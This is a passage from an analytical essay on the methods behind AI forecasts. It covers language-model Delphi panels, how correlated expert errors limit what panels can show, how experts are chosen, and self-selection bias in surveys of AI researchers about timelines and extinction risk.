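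That shows the procedure is repeatable, but not that it is right, and it isn't repeatable enough for a safety case. Barrett and colleagues calculate that an argument with seven independent, necessary parts requires 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% overall, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. A procedure whose results vary by five percentage points can't distinguish 99.3% from 95%, and 95% confidence in each of the seven parts would give only 70% overall.

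### Five personas, one model

The obvious objection to all these panels is that copies of one model are not independent judges. Lorenz and Fritz provide the best evidence on this. In their repeat of the ransomware study, five specialist personas with different careers, running on the same model, differed by 2.4 percentage points per task in the first round, while the same persona running on different models differed by 4.8. After the feedback, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, while the difference between models fell only to 4.4, about nine times as large.

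In the repeat of the Cybench workshop, replacing the five specialists with five identical superforecasters also made little difference, moving the panels' estimates by an average of two to three points. The persona seems to affect the wording of an answer more than its substance.

Agreement among a panel of models is not evidence that its answer is right, and the spread of its final answers greatly understates the uncertainty. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the spread of answers before any feedback, and at the differences between models. But different models have probably been trained on much of the same text. For AI milestones, that text includes the published dates from surveys of AI researchers, so a model that gives a date in the 2040s for high-level machine intelligence may just be repeating those surveys.

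A model panel still saves considerable time and money. A human Delphi with three rounds usually takes three or four months, and its members may charge hundreds of dollars an hour. A researcher can rerun a model panel whenever the evidence changes. When Lorenz and Fritz added recent measurements to the ice-sheet briefing, for example, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. Researchers could also cheaply run several different models on a draft questionnaire to find ambiguous questions before the human experts see it, and perhaps to fill in routine numbers close to existing data. Counting the models as additional experts would be a mistake, and a model panel does not measure what researchers believe.

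Some panels of language models produce qualitative scenarios rather than numerical forecasts. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) describes one such panel, whose scenarios for the future of generative AI covered regulation and geopolitical tension, among other topics. These scenarios may give planners ideas, but nobody can score their accuracy.

### The missing date

The cyber studies ask what follows if a model can do something, and leave open when a model will do it. To get a forecast for a particular date, an analyst would have to combine the experts' conditional estimates with a forecast of the benchmark:

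P(success at date t) = Σ P(success, given that k is the hardest task solved) × P(k is the hardest task solved at date t),

where the sum runs over the tasks. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the best model available to criminals on some date can get no further than the third Cybench task in the table, and a 70% chance that it can get as far as the fourth. With the averages for all the experts, the chance of a successful attack is

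0.3 × 35% + 0.7 × 48% = 44%.

It is 53% with group A's averages and 32% with group B's. Knowing exactly which tasks models will solve, and when, would not remove this difference, because the groups disagree about what solving the tasks means.

The same two-part structure applies to AI milestones. LEAP's panelists have forecast when models will reach given scores and time horizons. No panel described here has used a structured procedure to estimate how likely a model with those results is to meet the definition of a larger milestone, such as the full automation of labour. The inference from benchmark to milestone is less direct in that case than in the malware scenario, and experts may well disagree about it more. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their risk-modelling method works for diffuse effects that build up over time, and they give disruption of the labour market as an example.

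An analyst could start with a smaller milestone, such as the date when models reliably complete eight-hour software tasks, and add seed questions about near-term results. Every part of that procedure already exists, but the human studies on AI have so far used only some of them.

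## How panel size and self-selection limit what a panel shows

The human panels that estimated the effect of AI on cyberattacks had five to nine members, while AI Impacts gets answers from thousands of researchers. Nine people can be enough for a good forecast, but they are far too few to measure what researchers across a field believe.

### Ten experts or three hundred

Averaging forecasts helps because one expert's mistakes partly cancel another's, but it doesn't remove mistakes that everyone shares. AI researchers read many of the same papers and see the same benchmark results, so when one of them expects a milestone later than it actually arrives, the others probably do too.

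Suppose n experts have errors of the same typical size, and every pair of errors has a correlation of r. If σ² is the variance of one expert's error, the variance of the average error is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

For k experts with unrelated errors it would be σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the panel is worth:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If the errors of any two experts have a correlation r of 0.5, ten experts give as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and three hundred give as much as 2.0. No panel, however large, can give more information than 1/r independent experts, which here is two. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that the value of each added source can fall very rapidly when sources are dependent in this way.

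If a single expert typically misses a milestone by ten years, averaging three hundred experts instead of ten improves the forecast by only about four months. The average of ten misses by about 7.4 years and the average of three hundred by about 7.1.

The 0.5 is an illustration, but it is not far above 0.39, the average correlation between experts on 40 of Cooke's panels. If errors on AI milestones had a correlation of 0.39, ten experts would be equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 2.6.

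An analyst with a panel of ten therefore gains more from varied experts than from extra ones. Suppose all ten forecast a milestone by extending benchmark trends, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The analyst replaces five of them with economists who reason from how earlier technologies spread. The economists' errors also have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, but none with the first group's. Each group of five is equivalent to 1.7 independent experts, so the new panel is equivalent to 3.3, while a panel of 300 experts who all extended benchmark trends would be equivalent to about two.

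Adding variety to a panel can make its forecast worse if the newcomers know much less. Under equal weighting, adding a second expert whose errors are unrelated to the first's makes the forecast worse if her typical error is more than about 1.7 times the first expert's. It is also hard to tell in advance whose errors will be unrelated. Seed questions give some indication, but with ten seeds the measured correlation between two experts' errors has a standard error of about 0.3.

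### Choosing experts by reputation

Risk analysts' panels are about as small as you would expect from this arithmetic. Cooke's 49 studies had about 11 experts each, and Rowe and Wright recommend five to 20 for a Delphi panel.

Analysts can find these experts by asking senior people in the field for names, as in the Great Lakes study. Peer nomination turns up people an outsider would miss. But people tend to recommend colleagues who think as they do, which raises r. An analyst could counter this by asking each nominee to name the best-informed person they disagree with.

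People also nominate those they respect. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether that respect predicts performance. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, each with 13 to 25 specialists in a subject such as public health, quarantine or frog biology. After brief introductions, participants privately rated themselves and everyone else from 0 to 10 on how well each person would do on a set of test questions. They then answered five to ten factual questions from their field, discussed the answers and answered again.

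The specialists' ratings of their own expertise correlated with their colleagues' ratings of them at 0.68 to 0.94, even in workshops where most participants had never met before and had heard each other speak for only about a minute.

The ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. On the final answers, the correlation between a person's rating and accuracy ranged from −0.12 to 0.47, where a positive number means that higher-rated people came closer to the truth. None of the six correlations was statistically significant, but the workshops were small. In a group of 20, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, and one workshop of that size fell just short. Five of the six correlations were positive, and the pooled correlation is roughly 0.18. Reputation probably carries some information about accuracy, but a correlation of that size accounts for only about 3% of the differences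 in accuracy between people.

Burgman and colleagues also report that the group's average usually did at least as well as its most highly regarded member. The comparison favours the group, because it uses the group's average after discussion but that member's answers from before discussion, and discussion improved average accuracy in every workshop.

These were questions of fact, so the answers don't directly show who can predict when an AI milestone will arrive. If anything, reputation should be a worse guide there. Weather forecasters improve with experience because they learn the next day whether they were right, whereas someone who forecasts human-level AI may wait decades to find out. If the goal is accuracy, fame is a weak reason to put someone on a panel, and a different way of thinking about the problem is often a better one.

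### Who counts as the field

A poll needs more people than a forecast does, because each person's opinion is part of what the poll measures. If nine experts were a random sample of a large field evenly split on a question, the margin of error would be about 33 percentage points.

A pollster must first define the population, everyone whose views the poll is meant to describe. She then needs a sampling frame, the list of people she could invite. The result has coverage error if people missing from the list hold different views from those on it, and nonresponse bias if people who ignore the invitation hold different views from those who answer.

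*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, examines in detail the US Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey of American adults. The survey can lose people both before and after the bureau draws its sample. The bureau has a list of addresses, but it has a phone number or email address for only about 81% of the households, so the rest can't receive an invitation. It picks about a million people at random from those it can reach, and about 75,000 answer. The random selection doesn't correct for either loss.

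Nobody keeps a comparable list of AI researchers, and there is no agreed definition of who would belong on one. AI Impacts invites people who publish at leading AI venues. This criterion is sensible because anyone can check who meets it, but it includes a student who helped with one paper and excludes an engineer who trains frontier models and publishes nothing. LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers, who might neither publish at those venues nor train models.

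Suppose 48% of a field's 10,000 published authors expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2045. So do 60% of its 5,000 company engineers who don't publish, and 30% of its 15,000 scientists who use machine learning in other subjects.

| Who counts as an AI researcher | People | Share expecting HLMI by 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Published authors | 10,000 | 48% |
| Authors and company engineers | 15,000 | 52% |
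| Authors, engineers and scientists in other subjects | 30,000 | 41% |

Everybody in this example answers honestly, so none of the differences comes from nonresponse. Yet one pollster could report that most AI researchers expect HLMI by 2045 and another that most do not, and both would be right about the people they chose to count. If the pollster means authors and engineers but has a list of authors only, her coverage error is the share of people missing from the list multiplied by the difference in views:

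1/3 × (48% − 60%) = −4 percentage points.

Inviting more authors can't reduce the error that comes from treating authors at leading AI venues as the whole field. A pollster can avoid this error by describing the results as the views of "authors at leading AI venues", as long as news headlines use the same description.

### What 2,778 answers can hide

In 2023, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers and received 2,778 answers. Even if the list were a perfect description of the field, those who answered might differ from those who didn't. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a formula for the resulting error:

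error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

The error is the average opinion of those who answered minus the average opinion of everyone on the list. The share who answered is f, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion across the whole list. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation across the whole list between people's opinions and whether they answered, coded as 1 if they did and 0 if they didn't.

The error equals the covariance between answering and opinion, divided by f. That covariance is ρ times σ times the standard deviation of the ones and zeros, which is √(f(1 − f)), so dividing by f gives the formula. Because the derivation uses only algebra, the formula holds for every survey, random or not, provided that the answers record what people really think. The formula therefore leaves out wording effects, such as the 17-year gap between the two ways of asking about HLMI.

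For 2,778 answers from 20,000 people, f is 0.139 and the square root is 2.49. Nobody knows ρ for this survey, so take a hypothetical value of 0.05. The error is then

0.05 × 2.49 = 0.12 standard deviations.

If half the field holds some opinion, σ is 0.5, and about 56% of respondents will hold it. That is an error of six points. A random sample would typically be that far out if it had only

1 / 0.1245² ≈ 65

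members. But a pollster who treated the 2,778 answers as a random sample would report a margin of error of about two points, and her range of 54% to 58% would exclude the true figure.

A correlation of 0.05 means that 15.6% of the people who hold the opinion answer the survey, compared with 12.2% of those who don't, a difference that seems negligible. The table gives the same calculation for other hypothetical correlations, assuming a true share of 50%.

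| Correlation | Response rate, holders of the opinion | Response rate, everyone else | Share among respondents | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14.2% | 13.5% | 51% | 1,613 |
| 0.02 | 14.6% | 13.2% | 52% | 403 |
| 0.05 | 15.6% | 12.2% | 56% | 65 |
| 0.10 | 17.3% | 10.4% | 62% | 16 |

Such gaps could arise because people who think AI will soon transform the world may be keener to fill in a long questionnaire about it. People who are tired of hearing that prediction may also be keener to respond. These two motives would push the result in opposite directions, so a reader can't tell from the formula which way to correct a published date.

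Meng applied the formula to the 2016 American presidential election. He estimated from a large survey that the correlation between answering and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. With that correlation, a poll of 2.3 million people, 1% of the electorate, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. The same correlation would be harmless for a list of 20,000 researchers, because chance alone produces correlations that large in a random sample. The bias, measured in standard errors of a random sample of the same size, is ρ√N, where N is the size of the population. This is about 76 for the American electorate and less than one for the researchers.

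### The vaccine surveys of 2021

Pollsters rarely learn what the people who ignored them would have said. During the COVID-19 pandemic they could, because survey researchers asked Americans whether they had been vaccinated while health authorities counted the doses. Bradley and colleagues compared three surveys with the count by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). (The Delphi in the name of the largest is a research group at Carnegie Mellon University and has nothing to do with the Delphi method.)

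| Survey | Typical number of answers | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4 points |

According to Harvard (2021), the Delphi–Facebook survey was overestimating the vaccinated share of adults by 17 percentage points by the end of May, at 70% compared with the CDC's 53%. In April its estimate was already no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than ten people, yet its published margins of error were too small to see on a chart. The smallest survey's 95% ranges contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves.

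The Delphi–Facebook team invited a random sample of active Facebook users, who then chose whether to answer. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses, gave tablets to members without internet access, and got answers from about half of those it asked. The CDC's count may be inaccurate, but a 5% error would still leave Delphi–Facebook's estimate between 14 and 20 points too high.

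Small surveys can be inaccurate too. Bradley and colleagues looked at three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two also missed the CDC figure. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys with vaccination records for people aged 18 to 59. The median error was 9.8 points, and 29 of the surveys missed by more than their own margins of error. In India, *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found that a survey with about 25,000 answers was less accurate than one with about 2,700.

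The American figures imply a correlation of about 0.01 between answering the Facebook survey and being vaccinated. Self-selection was still stronger there than in the AI example, which assumed a correlation of 0.05, because far less than 1% of American adults answered in any week and the same correlation means much stronger self-selection when so few people answer. To turn 53% into 70%, vaccinated adults must have been about twice as likely to answer as unvaccinated ones. In the AI example, holders of the opinion were only 1.3 times as likely to answer as everyone else. If they were twice as likely, 67% of respondents would hold an opinion that half the field holds, and the correlation would be 0.13. The 0.05 is therefore a fairly cautious assumption.

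The parallel has limits. Some respondents may have falsely reported being vaccinated, in which case part of the 17 points comes from false answers rather than self-selection. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an early version of the American study, objects that Meng's framework doesn't account for errors of this kind, and that the correlation doesn't help in judging whether a survey is good enough for tracking trends.

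The change between AI Impacts surveys looked more trustworthy than any single forecast date, but this holds only if the bias is constant. Even constant self-selection can produce a bias that changes as the true figure changes. In a vaccination survey, for example, if vaccinated people are always twice as likely to answer as unvaccinated people, a true rate of 5% appears as 10% and a true rate of 53% as 69%. The survey then shows a rise of about 60 points when the real one is 48. Both big American vaccination surveys exaggerated the rise.

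Smaller changes are distorted less. Suppose the share of researchers who expect HLMI by 2045 rises from 20% to 40%, and those who expect it are always twice as likely to answer. The surveys would show a rise from 33% to 57%. The two levels would be 13 and 17 points too high, but the rise would be only four points too large. Surveys therefore still measure trends more reliably than levels, as long as the same kinds of people keep answering.

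### Why the response rate is a weak guide

Under Meng's formula, a low response rate does not bias a survey if responding is unrelated to opinion. This matters for AI surveys because their response rates are low and readers often judge surveys by that rate. Suppose half a field holds some view. If 10.2% of the people who hold it respond and 9.8% of the others do, the overall response rate is 10% and measured support for the view is 51%. If 70% of the first group and 50% of the second respond, the overall rate is 60%, but measured support is 58%.

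Evidence from real surveys is mixed. *Against All Odds* describes two older meta-analyses, one by Groves and one by Groves and Peytcheva, which found that nonresponse rates were not a good indicator of nonresponse bias. A later meta-analysis by Cornesse and Bosnjak, covering 69 papers, found that surveys with higher response rates tend to have less bias. Both findings can be true, because a tendency across many surveys may be too weak to predict much about the bias in any one of them.

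A high response rate limits how much non-response can distort a result. If 90% of a field answers and 56% of respondents hold an opinion, the share in the whole field must be between about 50% and 60%, whatever the other 10% think. If only 2,778 of 20,000 people answer and 56% of them hold the opinion, the share could be between 8% and 94%. The extremes are implausible, but any narrower range depends on an assumption about the 17,222 people who didn't answer. Pollsters can partly test that assumption by comparing respondents with the rest of the list on known traits, and can reweight the answers to adjust for differences. But Household Pulse weighted its answers by education and race and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points.

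Since inviting more people doesn't remove self-selection, a pollster might do better to invite fewer. She could pick 600 names at random from the list of 20,000, offer each person a decent fee, and phone those who don't reply. Suppose half of them answer, with a response rate of 53% among people who hold the opinion being measured and 47% among those who don't. Self-selection then causes an error of three points. Chance causes a typical error of about three points, because she has only 300 answers, and the two combine to a typical error of about four. The error in the hypothetical survey with 2,778 answers was six points. The improvement depends entirely on the fee and the phone calls bringing in people who would otherwise not have answered. If people who hold the opinion are still 1.3 times as likely to answer as everyone else, the self-selection error is still six points, and the smaller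 sample makes the total error larger than in the bigger survey.

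## Who answers surveys of AI researchers

The surveys behind well-known AI forecasts range in size from 21 people at one conference to more than 4,000 researchers around the world. Their organisers also chose whom to invite in very different ways, which makes the results hard to compare.

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled four groups of experts and summarised several earlier polls, including the first two in the table below. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI researchers mainly about their attitudes to risk. O'Donovan and colleagues published a much larger survey the same year. Its figures come from Grace (2025), whose *FAQ* defends her own AI Impacts surveys and compares them with this rival one. The newest entry is a poll by Cybernews, a technology news site, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii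 avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

| Survey | Whom the organisers invited | Invited | Answered | Response rate | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2009 | People at one conference on general AI | – | 21 | Unknown | 2045 (Nobel-level research) |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | People at one conference on machine intelligence | About 85 | 35 | 41% | 2050 |
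| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Two conference groups, a Greek AI association, 100 top-cited authors | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | – | 259 on HLMI | Above 15% | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Authors at the same two conferences | 2,652 | 524 | 20% | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | A random half of authors at the same two | About 4,300 | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
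| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at six venues | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Authors at the same six | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 |
| Field, published 2025 | Mostly conference authors, plus students and safety researchers | 1,090 | 111 | 10% | – |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, published 2025 | AI researchers | About 100,000 | About 4,250 | 4% | – |
| Cybernews, 2026 | People who have worked on AI papers | – | 103 | – | 2029–2031 (AGI) |

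The dates are for different milestones. Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is much easier than doing every task better and more cheaply. Cybernews asked about a system that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks. Of its 103 respondents, 22% think such a system already exists, 24% expect one within two years, and 19% expect one in three to five years. The median forecast is therefore three to five years, but without knowing how Cybernews found its respondents, it is hard to say whose opinion this is.

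The response rates also depend on whom the organisers count as invited. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066, but 1,607 of the addresses didn't work. The 2,778 answers are 15% of the working addresses but 13% of the names. In 2024, according to Portfolio, AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 of the 2,052 respondents. Since nearly a quarter of the respondents were invited by mistake, many of the other invitations probably were too, so the response rate among actual authors could be higher or lower than 10%.

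### Twenty-one people at one conference

Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel surveyed people at the 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, which is for researchers who want to build general systems rather than solve particular problems. They called the survey "an expert assessment" in the title of their 2011 paper. Participants answered on paper and not anonymously. They gave a 50% chance that AI would pass a nine-year-old's school exams by 2030, pass the Turing test (holding a conversation that people can't tell from a human's) by 2040, and do Nobel-level research by 2045.

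A median based on 21 answers is very imprecise. Even if the respondents were a random sample of a larger group, the 95% range for that group's median would run from the sixth-earliest answer to the sixth-latest, which covers about half the sample. The respondents had also travelled to a conference about building general AI, and a larger sample of such people would still leave out people who thought that goal was hopeless.

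A poll at a different conference had very different results. In 2006, Dartmouth College held AI@50 to mark the 50th anniversary of the workshop that founded the field. The guests included all the surviving founders, other prominent researchers and a group of graduate students. Müller and Bostrom obtained the unpublished results of the poll, which asked for the earliest date when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and 41% chose "never".

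The Dartmouth question set a higher bar than Nobel-level research and offered "never" as an answer, so the two polls don't measure the same thing. Still, both groups could fairly call themselves experts, and reporting either result as the view of AI researchers in the late 2000s would have misled readers.

The enthusiasts surveyed at the conference on general AI expected AI to pass a nine-year-old's exams several years later than it did. By 2023, language models were passing far harder ones. So a group whose optimism makes it unrepresentative of the field can still underestimate progress.

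Sandberg and Bostrom polled attendees at another conference two years later and got a median of 2050 for human-level machine intelligence. Müller and Bostrom describe this group as a bit more guarded than the 2009 one, although many of the same people attended both meetings. With samples of 21 and 35, the difference could easily be due to chance or to how the questions were worded.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

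Müller and Bostrom wanted to find out "what probability the best experts currently assign" to high-level machine intelligence. They criticised earlier polls for using small samples and particular groups, and set out to do better with four groups:

- people who had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, many of them critical of big claims about AI
- people at two linked conferences on general AI, held in Oxford in 2012
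- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers
- the 100 living AI authors with the most citations.

| Group | Answered | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | Chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% | 18% |
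| General AI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% | 6% |
| Top-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% | 8% |

(The last column gives means, and the other forecasts are medians.)

Müller had organised the philosophy conference, and he and Bostrom had organised or hosted the two in Oxford. These conferences supplied 115 of the 170 responses (68%). The invitation carried both men's names and mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence. Conference attendees knew who was asking, and they were much more likely to answer. The group with the most unusual views had the highest response rate in the study, at 65%.

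The general-AI group made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of the responses, while the Greek association made up 46% of those invited and 15% of the responses. The published median for all respondents is 2040, the same as the general-AI group's and eight to ten years earlier than any other group's. The abstract gives a more cautious "around 2040–2050".

In a rough calculation, weighting the four groups' 50% dates by the number of people who answered gives an average of about 2045. Weighting them by the number invited, which corrects for uneven response, gives about 2048, less than three years later. The same change of weights lowers the average chance of an extremely bad outcome from 17% to 12%. The mix of respondents affects this estimate more because the groups disagreed much more about whether machine intelligence would be dangerous than about when it would arrive.

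Neither set of weights describes AI research as a whole. One gives Greek researchers 46% of the weight, far more than their share of the field, and the organisers chose the four lists partly because they could reach the people on them.

The medians also exclude "never" answers. Seven people chose "never" for the 50% date, and 28, a sixth of all respondents, chose it for the 90% date. Counting these answers as later than any year would push the overall median 90% date beyond the published 2075. AI Impacts kept such answers in its 2023 survey by coding "never" as 100 million years.

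### Do people who work on general AI expect it sooner?

The general-AI group's median 50% date was ten years earlier than the top-cited authors', which is some evidence that researchers working on general AI expect it sooner. But the Greek researchers gave the earliest 10% date, and the average 50% dates of the general-AI group and the top-cited authors were almost identical, at 2073 and 2072. The median is the better guide here because a few very late dates can distort an average. Only 29 top-cited authors answered, though, so while the ten-year gap is probably real, its size is hard to measure.

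The general-AI group stood out more on other questions. Its members put the chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI at 90%, compared with 50% among the top-cited authors. When asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 46% of the general-AI group and none of the top-cited authors included whole brain emulation (copying a particular brain in software).

People who work on general AI might expect it sooner because they know more about it, or they might have chosen the work because they already expected it to succeed. Suppose 300 of 1,000 students expect general AI by 2040. If 15% of them and 5% of the other 700 go into general-AI research, the recruits will be 45 people who expect it by 2040 and 35 who don't. The share who expect it by 2040 is then 56% among the recruits, compared with 30% among all the students, before any of them has learned anything from the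 work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises a similar concern that AI surveys in general may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

If researchers joined the field because they already expected AI milestones to arrive early, a poll of their views is still accurate as long as the pollster describes the group correctly. But an analyst who treats their early dates as the product of expertise is counting their reason for joining as evidence for the forecast.

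Asking people for forecast dates when they enter a field and again some years later would help separate the two explanations. If knowledge explains the gap, newcomers should start with the same views as other students and diverge as they learn, whereas selection should produce a gap from the first day. The AI Impacts data are only a weak substitute. Grace and colleagues found no significant link between how long respondents had worked in their area and when they expected HLMI, but the groups they compared had 36 to 65 people each, and none consisted of specialists in general AI. Seed questions would also help distinguish knowledge from selection.

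Comparisons between other groups have the same problem. Field asked people how far they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Safety researchers averaged 1.9, people in industry 2.9 and academics 3.2. Safety researchers were also more inclined to believe that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI. But only ten safety researchers took part, and Field had recruited most of them through a single fellowship programme. Also, few people would take up AI safety if they thought AGI was centuries away.

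Safety researchers were much more familiar than the academics with theoretical ideas about AI safety, but slightly less familiar with the harder machine-learning concepts. It isn't obvious which kind of knowledge helps people forecast when AI will reach a milestone.

The knowledge explanation is more plausible for the leading AI companies, whose staff see models before anyone else. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from such companies and from universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth driven by AI systems that improve AI. The company researchers may have had better evidence, but they had also chosen to work at these companies, and the interviews can't show which mattered more.

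### The case against the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts avoids the worst of these problems by contacting every author it can find at leading venues. Critics still doubt that the respondents are typical of the field. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey after newspapers reported its median estimate of a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity.

Critics point to the surveys' low response rates and the organisers' links to the AI safety community. About 83% of the people contacted in 2022 and 85% in 2023 didn't respond. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on risks from AI, funded the organisers. If researchers who worry about AI are more willing to take part, the survey will overstate how worried the field is. Self-selection could bias the forecast dates in the same way.

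Grace replies that 15% is a normal response rate. She cites a 2003 analysis of 199 online surveys, with a median of 26% and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. This is a fair defence against the charge that AI Impacts did an unusually poor job of collecting answers, but other surveys' low response rates are not evidence that this one is unbiased. She also says that funding for such work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please funders, and that much of the money goes on paying respondents $50 each to reduce bias. This concerns the organisers' motives, but even an honestly run survey could have self-selected respondents.

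### An invitation that hides the risk questions

Grace's main argument about self-selection is that most people couldn't have known what the survey would ask about when they agreed to take it. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk or extinction.

There is good but incomplete evidence that researchers worried about AI risk were not especially likely to respond. The invitation emails gave some of the organisers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier surveys. In 2022, Grace tried invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its warnings about AI. Each got an initial response rate of 8–9%. She says this was not a careful experiment, and similar rates don't prove that the same sort of people responded to each invitation. But it would be a bit of a coincidence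 if one logo attracted worried researchers and put off about as many others.

The reply does not resolve the concern for timeline forecasts. The invitation described a survey on "the future of AI progress", and researchers who are keen on that subject might forecast differently from those who find it boring. One of the links in the 2023 invitation led to the abstract of the 2016 paper, which Grace describes as "focusing entirely on timelines". This eases the worry that the risk questions affected who took part, but recipients who followed the link could learn the subject and see earlier forecasts before deciding whether to respond.

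### People who start and don't finish

Some critics suspected that researchers gave up in annoyance when they reached the questions about extinction. In the 2023 survey, about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. In Grace's worst case, the least worried 5% gave up before the end and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the second question on extinction, which would still leave the median answer at 5%.

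This reply applies to forecasts of dates as well as risk, because people who didn't drop out can't have biased either by leaving. People most often skipped the question about when AI researchers' own jobs could be automated, and 90% still answered it.

But the 95% completion rate is for 2023. In 2022, only 73% of respondents finished, so the argument is weaker for that survey and for any comparison between the two. The argument also covers only people who answered at least one question. Another 492 people, about 15% of those who opened the 2023 survey, left without answering any. If all of them had been less worried than everyone who stayed, the true median would be at about the 41st percentile of the recorded answers. That is just below the headline figure of 5%, since 42% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance. This extreme case is implausible, but it shows that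 the 5% figure is more sensitive to dropouts than Grace's example suggests. The argument also doesn't cover the roughly 15,000 people who never opened the survey.

### Who was missing

AI Impacts compared public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Women took part at about 66% of the base rate, authors with at least 1,000 citations at 69%, and people who studied in Asia as undergraduates at 84%.

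Studying in Asia is the trait with the clearest link to dates. Respondents who had done so expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. They made up about 39% of those who forecast HLMI and gave their region, so if they responded at 84% of the base rate, their share of the whole list was about 46%. Giving them their full share would move the average date earlier by

(0.46 − 0.39) × 11 = 0.8 years.

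They also gave higher chances of extinction. Grace is therefore right that this bias makes the survey's results less alarming than the field's views on both dates and risk, but the effect on dates is tiny.

Women made up only about a tenth of respondents. Their underrepresentation mainly affects the risk estimates, because women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Even if women had put HLMI 20 years later than men did, weighting their answers to match their share of the field would move the average date by only about a year.

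Highly cited authors were busy or uninterested, but citations had no significant link with forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The lack of a significant link is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each quarter of the citation ranking contained only 53 to 63 people. If individual dates have a standard deviation of 40 years, a ten-year difference between the most and least cited quarters could easily go undetected.

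The shortage of industry researchers is the most worrying gap for timelines, because the missing people may be those with the most recent information. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented in 2024, because these companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts uses to compile its list of researchers. The shortage makes little difference to the median estimate of the chance of extinction, which was 5% for people in both industry and academia.

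These researchers' views reach the public mostly through interviews, which have their own selection problems. Palisade Research, a non-profit, recently released interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found them through its own contacts and admits that safety team members are overrepresented.

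### People who had hardly thought about it

Grace's best evidence on risk comes from researchers with little interest in the subject. She looks only at those who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which meant at most that the subject had come up in conversation a few times. Their median chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. These researchers are unlikely to have joined the survey out of a passion for AI safety, so activists probably didn't produce the 5%.

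The test is less sensitive than it appears because people tend to give round numbers. When many respondents answer exactly 5%, the median can stay there even if the answers above and below it shift. Those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9%, so if interested people were more likely to take part, they could still have raised the mean, or the share of researchers who see at least a 10% risk.

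Two tables in the appendix of Grace and colleagues contradict each other, so critics would be unwise to rely on the first, which appears to show a much larger gap. In that table, 71% of the people who had thought a lot about the subject gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about it. The next table gives a median of 5% for the same outcomes in both groups, but if 71% of a group answer above 10%, the group's median must also be above 10%.

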